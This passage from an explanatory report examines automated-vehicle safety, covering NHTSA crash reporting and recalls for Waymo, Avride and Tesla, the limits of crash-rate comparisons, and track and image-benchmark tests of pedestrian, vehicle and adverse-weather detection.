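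Manufacturers certify that their own automated vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before they reach the road, but looks for defects afterwards. Since 2021 it has required named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets out the current rules, which took effect in June 2025 and are stricter for an automated driving system (ADS) than for Level 2 driver assistance.

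| Event | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report | Report |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report | No report |
| Property damage above a threshold, with none of the above | Report | No report |
| Dangerous manoeuvre without a crash | No report | No report |

A robotaxi operator owns its cars and receives data from them, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. A manufacturer without good remote data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, so a manufacturer that collects more data can appear to have more crashes.

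Companies must report crashes promptly, before they have verified the details. They may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions. An outsider would most need these fields to work out what the system misread.

NHTSA does not adjust its crash counts for fleet size or mileage because companies do not have to report either. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* gives national totals of 118 ADS crashes in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March. The drop could be due to safer driving, fewer miles or late reports.

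### From a complaint to a recall

When NHTSA's defects office suspects a problem, it opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer questions. It can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which may lead it to seek a recall. The manufacturer then files a report describing the defect and the remedy. If the problem seems to continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

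The opening document describes a suspicion, and the recall report is the manufacturer's own account. None of these documents is equivalent to an NTSB finding of probable cause. Waymo left the "description of the cause" field empty in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, but explained some of the causes elsewhere in the forms.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires traffic to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car did not hit anything, so the crash-reporting order did not apply, and NHTSA learned of the incident from media reports.

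Atlanta's school district recorded six such violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's had recorded 19 by 20 November, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. CBS News's *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district, the company refused.

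Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, most of the cars received a software release that changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. The system detected the bus and began to respond correctly, but then misinterpreted why the bus was not moving.

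Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area", but he gave no rates to support the comparison.

The fault does not explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to software that was not widely used before mid-September. Any violations in Atlanta between May and the summer must have had another cause.

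Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more violations had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. By late January the district's total was 23, according to Education Week (2026).

### A wrong answer from the supervisor

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later violations, which involved a human mistake. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

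The car first responded correctly, and the remote agent who was supposed to help it introduced the error. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered wrongly. The agent may have had a poor image, rushed or misunderstood the question, and each problem would need a different remedy. Waiting for a bus takes a minute or two and passing it could kill a child, so the car should require stronger evidence to pass than to wait. A single "No" from someone hundreds of miles away is weak evidence if the car's cameras detect flashing lights.

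Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers may be a low standard for this task. That would make Peña's claim more plausible but less reassuring.

### Did the repair work?

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first school-bus investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

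Violations did not necessarily become more frequent after the repair, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. The longer period could contain more incidents even if the monthly rate had halved. NHTSA's statement is also hard to reconcile with the districts' published totals, which put most violations before the repair. The agency may know of incidents elsewhere or be counting a different set. Still, repeated violations after the repair suggest that it was incomplete or that there was more than one cause.

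Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness catches it and an official pursues the case. Schools were also closed for part of that period. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) adds that Waymo promised to answer NHTSA's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

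### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down instead of stopping. The floodwater swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later.

The car had therefore detected the hazard and at least partly identified it, but it chose the wrong action. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle or an uncertain sensor reading, but it is not enough when the road may be impassable.

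Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it developed a permanent remedy, restricted where and when they could drive, based on weather and maps. Those restrictions depend on predicting floods correctly, and in May two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. The company then paused service in six cities. WDBO reports that an empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio earlier, on 4 April. Waymo's chronology in the recall report starts with the second San Antonio incident and omits this earlier warning.

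### Closed lanes and California's freeway restriction

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists six cases in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cases had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone.

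The "and/or" covers two different errors. The car may fail to recognise a row of cones as a closure, which calls for better classification, or it may recognise the closure but enter it to avoid another vehicle, which calls for different priorities. Waymo's update was meant to improve both and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

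The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents had followed corrective actions and an earlier restriction.

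Waymo acknowledged the restriction and stressed that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows it has corrected the problems.

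The next table shows where each of Waymo's failures seems to have occurred.

| Incident | Detection | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Worked | The car misread its own stop as blocking the bus | Followed from the misreading |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Worked well enough for the car to stop and ask | The remote agent gave a wrong answer | Followed from that answer |
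| Flooded road | Worked | Recognised a possible danger | Slowed instead of stopping |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Signs not recognised, for unknown reasons | No closure inferred | Drove on |
| Bay Area closures, May | Unclear | Failed in some or all cases | Wrong priority in some or all cases |
| Freeway incidents, November | Not yet public | Not yet public | Entered the closure; tried to pass the patrol |

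Better sensors alone would not have fixed most of these problems. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". His explanation fits the school bus incidents better than the Phoenix closures, where the cars did not recognise the signs.

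### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. This happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

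Waymo said publicly that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The company's benchmark for such comparisons is the surprise-based response model described earlier. With hard braking at 7 m/s², starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner would account for the gap between 6 and 14 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the difference matters because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

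The comparison seems to assume that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph. With the other assumptions unchanged, a car that began braking at the same point from a little under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have been going that slowly, or slower.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, including whether it obeyed speed limits near schools. The software could not have detected a child hidden behind an SUV, but it might have treated the surroundings as evidence that a child could appear. NHTSA will also examine what the car did after the impact, the stage when the Cruise car made its worst mistake.

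### Sixteen crashes with an operator on board

Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, kept an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin that happened while the automated driving system was driving and an operator was supervising. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects. One person reported a minor injury.

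The number of incidents is uncertain. NHTSA's document lists 18 report numbers for its 16 crashes, because three of the numbers belong to versions of the same report. Avride wrote in its later recall report that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents.

Only one of the crash records mentions an operator trying to intervene, according to Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*. Live in the Future, an anonymous website, turned this into an "intervention rate" of 6.25%, or one in 16. That calculation is wrong because a successful intervention prevents the crash and so produces no crash report. The same 16 reports are compatible with very different performances by the operators:

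| Dangerous manoeuvres by the ADS | Stopped by the operator | Crashes reported | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 160 | 144 | 16 | 90% |
| 1,600 | 1,584 | 16 | 99% |

The other 15 operators may also have acted, since a short narrative may leave out a late attempt to brake. To estimate the success rate, an analyst would need a record of every occasion when an operator took over, and a judgement about which of those would otherwise have ended in a crash. Avride told NHTSA that it had reviewed its disengagement and near-miss records, which are the right source for this, but its recall report gives no totals.

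In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride gave a reason for some of the failures. It wrote that its software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence" and with little warning, leaving the operator too little time to prevent a collision. The timing is plausible, because two cars 1.5 m apart in adjacent lanes would touch after 1.5 seconds if one drifted towards the other at 1 m/s. The average take-over time in the driving experiments was 2.7 seconds, so even an operator watching closely could react too late.

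But this does not explain the cases with stationary objects or slow traffic ahead, which an operator could often have seen much earlier. In those cases the operator may have been inattentive, or may have waited for the car to brake, as the Volvo employees on the test track did, and the public records don't show which.

Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. It said updates released between January and March had already fixed the sideways manoeuvres, and that it was adding a collision warning for the operator. The warning would help only if it came early enough for the operator to react, and software that assigns high confidence to a bad manoeuvre may not give one.

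### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and added software to detect when glare, fog or dust obscured the cameras' view. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in poor visibility.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. Just Auto reports that NHTSA was also checking whether six more crashes were related.

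In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect that common conditions had impaired its view, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also describes other crashes, identified in Tesla's responses, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD apparently failed both to detect what was on the road and to detect that its view was impaired. The second failure matters more to a supervisor, because a driver who receives no alert may reasonably assume that the cameras are working, just as the Gettysburg's crew assumed that IFF was working.

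Tesla estimated that if the cars had had a later update to the degradation software, it might have affected three of the nine crashes but probably would not have changed the other six.

Crash reports can also be slow to reach the regulator. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing the update the next day. It also told NHTSA that limits in how it labelled its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported.

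The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for monthly mileage with FSD and other driving modes, how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog and glare, and material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title alone is not evidence of what radar would have done in these nine crashes. Emergency-braking tests can address that question more directly, because testers can repeat the same approach with and without glare.

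The mileage would help NHTSA calculate a crash rate, but total miles aren't enough to judge whether nine crashes is high or low. That also depends on how far people drove with FSD in fog, dust or low sun, and on how many of those drivers intervened in time.

### Crash rates and their denominators

Waymo usually answers criticism of particular incidents by pointing to its overall record. In December 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). By November 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

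NPR notes that two outside publications, the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, also support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. However, the federal data come from reports that the companies file, so even an independent analysis relies on the companies' own reporting of crashes.

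Raw totals can give the opposite impression. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026, or 94%. But that share is a poor measure of safety if Waymo also drove most of the miles. The California State Assembly says Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in the state since 2023, while companies testing there logged about 9 million in the year to November 2025. These mileage figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to calculate a proper crash rate.

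A fair comparison also needs human drivers facing similar conditions. City streets, freeways, rain and darkness carry different risks, and Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate. Its interim remedy for floods kept its cars from driving some dangerous miles that people still drove, which can make Waymo look safer by comparison. Differences in reporting can make it look less safe, because people often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo has to report many of its own.

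Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Live in the Future repeats a Waymo total of 170.7 million miles without a human driver. At a rough US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about two fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as the average would still have about a 13% chance of having none. Injury crashes are more common, so they allow a more precise comparison, although definitions of an injury crash vary.

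A low average crash rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, while an automated fleet has 0.5 on ordinary roads but 40 in construction zones, which make up one in every thousand miles it drives. The fleet's overall rate is about 0.54, or 87% below the human rate, even though its rate in construction zones is ten times the human rate.

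Crash rates omit failures that don't cause a collision, including the violations behind Waymo's 12 citations linked to the school-bus fault. The citations came over about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly 2 million miles a week. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but nearly all of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't show how often the cars failed when they met one. If they had met 1,000 stopped buses, they would have passed 1.2% of them illegally, and if they had met 100, the figure would be 12%.

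Vehicles that share software can repeat the same mistake across a fleet, as with Amazon's drones. Five Waymo cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, seven did in the Bay Area a month later, and three drove into the same closure in November. A regulator therefore has reason to act on a few similar incidents even when the fleet's average crash rate is low.

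## Controlled tests of machine perception

Crash records seldom show whether a car would have braked for the same person in better light or different clothes, but tests on a track or with stored images can. Knowing how the software decides that an object is there makes the test results easier to interpret.

### From sensor returns to a confirmed object

A camera detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures. In each frame it proposes many boxes that might contain an object, and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then merges boxes that overlap heavily and discards any that score below a confidence threshold. Lidar and radar detectors do much the same with points and echoes.

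Suppose that in one frame the software detects a car with a confidence score of 0.92, a pedestrian with 0.41, and a signpost's shadow, which it mislabels "pedestrian", with 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports only the car. At 0.3 it also reports the pedestrian, and at 0.1 it reports the shadow too. This threshold is the decision threshold of signal detection theory, so moving it trades misses for false alarms without changing d′.

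A tracker reduces both errors by using several frames. It predicts where each object should appear next, matches new detections to those predictions, and confirms an object only after enough matches. Suppose the detector has a 70% chance of finding a real pedestrian in each frame, and the tracker requires three detections in five frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of confirming the pedestrian is

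10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

If each frame has a 5% chance of a false detection at some empty spot, the same sum gives about a 0.1% chance of confirming a false object there in any half-second window. An hour contains 7,200 such windows, so the rule would still confirm about eight false objects an hour at that spot.

Confirmation also takes time. At 10 frames a second, five frames last half a second, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m. A car that has to start braking within 1.6 seconds would spend almost a third of that time on confirmation. Uber's one-second braking suppression in Tempe was a cruder way to protect against false alarms.

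### When the same error repeats in every frame

Low sun or fog can hide a pedestrian in every frame of an approach, and a reflection can look like a person for just as long. The calculation ignores this because it treats frames as independent. The right-hand column below shows the results when the average error rates per frame are the same but some errors persist. On one approach in five, glare hides the pedestrian throughout, and on the others the detector finds the pedestrian in 87.5% of frames. At one empty spot in 100, the detector reports a pedestrian in every frame, and at the rest it does so in about 4% of frames.

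| Outcome | Independent errors | Some persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrian confirmed, three detections in five frames | 84% | 79% |
| Real pedestrian confirmed, three detections in ten frames | 99.8% | 80% |
| False object confirmed, three detections in five frames | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Waiting longer nearly eliminates independent misses but hardly affects persistent ones. A benchmark that scores single images would rate the two detectors as equal.

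### Reflective clothing at night

Braking tests provide some evidence of persistent errors in production cars. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes 167 test runs by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in one of its 53 runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%.

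The next table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams. The US government recommends 20 lux for crosswalk lighting.

| Clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
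| Black with a reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these figures come from only about four runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The bottom row is more convincing, because neither car slowed for the strips at any lighting level, including an intermediate one. If the detectors had missed the dummy at random from frame to frame, the cars should have braked in at least some of those runs.

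Strips on the joints help drivers because drivers recognise the pattern of movement as a person walking. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may instead have registered separate pieces, though they could not inspect the software. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed had radar. That car's radar evidently did not trigger the brakes on its own, perhaps because the system also needed the camera to recognise a person.

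Kidd and Spivey tested reflective strips on black clothing, which road workers do not wear, and left open whether strips on a fluorescent background would do better. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) partly answers this question. The American motoring association tested four 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph, using a dummy in certified high-visibility work clothing. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, so the problem also occurs with standard work clothing.

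AAA also found that the cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions with a dummy in ordinary clothes, up from none in its 2019 tests. Four models are too few to represent the whole market, but other results also point to rapid improvement. According to FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards*, the redesigned 2026 CX-5 earned a good rating in IIHS's pedestrian test, which includes night runs. The 2023 Mazda's results are therefore a poor guide to the current model, although the rating does not show that the new car recognises reflective strips.

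### Motorcycles, lorries and higher speeds

IIHS used to test braking behind another vehicle at only 12 and 25 mph, with a target that resembled a passenger car. It ended that test in 2022 because every vehicle was getting the top rating. *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2023) reports tests of five top-rated models at 31 to 44 mph, with other targets as well. The cars gave a collision warning in about nine of ten runs towards the standard car target, fewer than eight of ten towards school buses, fire engines and trailers, and about seven of ten towards motorcycles.

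A motorcycle is harder to detect partly because it is narrow. A motorcycle 0.8 m wide looks as wide in a camera image at 44 m as a 1.8 m wide car does at 100 m. A detector that needed both to be the same number of pixels wide would therefore find the motorcycle at less than half the distance. Lorries also cause trouble, despite their size. IIHS researchers think that their dimensions confuse the software, perhaps because they are unusual.

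The current IIHS front crash prevention test includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer, and runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph. In April 2024, three of the first ten small SUVs tested earned a good or acceptable rating. By the following February, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles did, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). All seven poor-rated models hit the motorcycle in the 31 mph test. Even the systems rated acceptable failed to avoid it in the 43 mph test, and some vehicles were still going more than 25 mph when they hit it.

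The test also awards points for a warning at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, hard braking must start 1.4 seconds before impact to stop the car in time, which leaves the driver 0.7 seconds to react. So a warning that earns full marks can come too late for a driver who was looking away, and automatic braking matters more at that speed.

Progress has been slower in work vehicles. CollisionWeek's *Cargo Vans and Work Pickups Lag in First IIHS Commercial Vehicle Crash Avoidance Ratings* (2026) reports that only one of 11 vans and heavy pickups, the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter, earned a good rating for braking behind other vehicles, while nine were rated marginal or poor. The vehicles did better in the pedestrian test. Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks And Cargo Vans* lists only two poor ratings in that test, for the Chevrolet Express and its GMC twin.

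### Detectors trained on clear days

Image benchmarks show a detector's output directly, whereas track tests show only whether the car brakes. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on about 12,000 clear daytime images and tested them in conditions absent from that training data. The overall score, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, measures how well a detector ranks real objects above false ones across all thresholds. The last two columns show results for YOLO11m, one of the better detectors.

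| Condition | Fall in overall score, five detectors | Share of people that YOLO11m found | Share of its "person" reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | | 55% | 75% |
| Fog | 0–3% | 45% | 72% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 47% | 81% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 42% | 72% |
| Night | 50–63% | 36% | 74% |

At night, YOLO11m detected far fewer people, but its detections were about as reliable as before. A supervisor watching its output would see fewer boxes and no burst of false alarms. The detector's score for people across all thresholds also fell by 35%, so a stricter threshold does not fully explain the decline.

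The fall in the overall score at night exaggerates the problem, because the score gives each class equal weight and the night images contained only 22 trucks and 57 buses. YOLO11m's score for cars fell by 22%. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different datasets, so some of the change may reflect different streets or cameras. For example, the detector scored higher on buses in fog than on clear days, which fog itself can hardly explain.

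Buses were also the rarest class in training, with 2,732 examples compared with almost 140,000 for cars. They had the largest loss in rain, based on 200 buses in the test. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to size, structure and contrast, but a shortage of training examples could produce a similar pattern.

*FogDrive* (2026), a study with synthetic fog, found that training on a mix of fog densities improved detection without any extra data. Training on foggy images also worked better than using software to remove the fog first.

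### Combining sensors when one is wrong

*FogDrive* also found that adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density. The simulated fog did not degrade the radar, however, so the test shows the benefit of adding a working sensor but not what happens when one sensor gives false readings.

How well a system detects pedestrians in fog depends on how its software combines the camera and radar evidence. Suppose fog cuts the camera's chance of detecting a pedestrian to 10% while radar keeps a 90% chance, each has a 5% chance of a false detection, and their errors are independent.

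| Rule for reporting an object | Real pedestrian reported | False object reported |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 91% | 9.8% |
| Both must agree | 9% | 0.25% |

The first rule still works when the camera can't see, but it accepts every false radar echo, while the second filters out false echoes but misses whatever the camera misses. Software that could detect when the camera was obscured would rely more on radar in fog and require both sensors to agree in clear air. A network trained to combine sensor data may do something like this, but only if its training included such faults.

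Researchers can create sensor faults artificially. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes a benchmark with 27 kinds of damage to camera and lidar data, and a separate set of real fog recordings with visibility of 20 to 100 m. Better software cannot remove every limit in such fog. If a car's cameras can see only 20 m ahead, and the car needs half a second to confirm an object and then brakes at 7 m/s², it must stay below about 49 km/h to stop in time.

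### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A detector whose confidence dropped in fog could slow the car or alert its supervisor. Researchers test whether confidence scores are reliable by comparing them with accuracy. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, detections scored around 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

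Mahin and colleagues found that this gap stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for the three YOLO detectors. For DETR, a detector with a different design, it was 0.44 on clear days and 0.58 at night. Unfamiliar conditions therefore do not affect every detector's scores in the same way. YOLO11m's good result covers only the objects it reported. It missed 64% of the people at night, and a missed person gets no score that could serve as a warning. The average gap can also be small because there are many low-scoring candidates, even when the few high scores that trigger braking are less reliable.

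Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can be worse. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on driving questions about images with artificial glare, fog, blur or obscured patches of lens. On one set of questions, about objects, counts and directions, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30%. Its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If that gap was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence stayed at about 92% or 93%.

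Nvidia's Alpamayo, a model built for driving, lost less accuracy under glare, falling from 50% to 45%. Its accuracy fell to 44% when patches of the lens were obscured, though this had little effect on Qwen. All five models were small enough to be considered for use in a car, so larger ones might do better. The models were also tested on answering questions, which is a different task from braking.

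Damaging the images changed the models' accuracy by only about two points on questions based on French driving-theory tests. Another experiment suggests that this may reflect guessing rather than robustness. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that many models did about as well with a black image as with the real one, probably because they guessed common answers such as "going ahead". People's accuracy fell when the images were damaged, as it should if they were using them.

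Fatigue does not explain these errors, because a detector's parameters normally stay fixed while the car is driving, so a replayed recording should produce the same scores in the tenth hour as in the first. A car's errors can still increase during a long drive, as a tired operator's do, if dirt on the lens or a lower sun changes the input. A rest would make no difference, but cleaning the lens or training the detector on low sun may help.

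### From test scores to crash risk

In the 2023 IIHS research, cars with collision warning and automatic braking had 53% fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles than cars without them, 41% fewer with motorcycles and 38% fewer with medium or heavy trucks. The track tests had also found passenger cars easiest to detect. The reductions in road crashes were smaller than the track warning rate of nine runs in ten. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different model years, and speeds, weather and drivers' responses vary on real roads.

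An average score also depends on how much weight each type of case gets. When a passenger vehicle rear-ends another vehicle, the struck vehicle is also a passenger vehicle in 97% of all crashes, but it is a motorcycle or a large truck in about 43% of fatal ones. Suppose a system gives a warning on 90% of approaches to passenger vehicles and 70% of approaches to the others. Its average score is 89% when weighted by all of these crashes and 81% when weighted by only the fatal ones.

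Darkness has a similar effect on automatic braking for pedestrians. Kidd and Spivey cite a finding that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have no benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark, though some of these are on lit streets, so the reduction in deaths may be well below 27%.

Manufacturers may also design their systems to suit the test. IIHS had rated the Honda CR-V "advanced" at avoiding pedestrians at night, in tests with dummies wearing black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard dummy can encourage software that works on little else, and they recommend testing with more varied clothing.

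Image benchmarks are further removed from crashes because they usually count a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement the same as one about to step in front of the car, and they leave out speed, braking and the supervisor. A company can reduce crashes without improving its detector by slowing its cars or keeping them off foggy roads. IIHS (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than human drivers', even though the company's recalls show that its cars repeatedly misjudged particular scenes.
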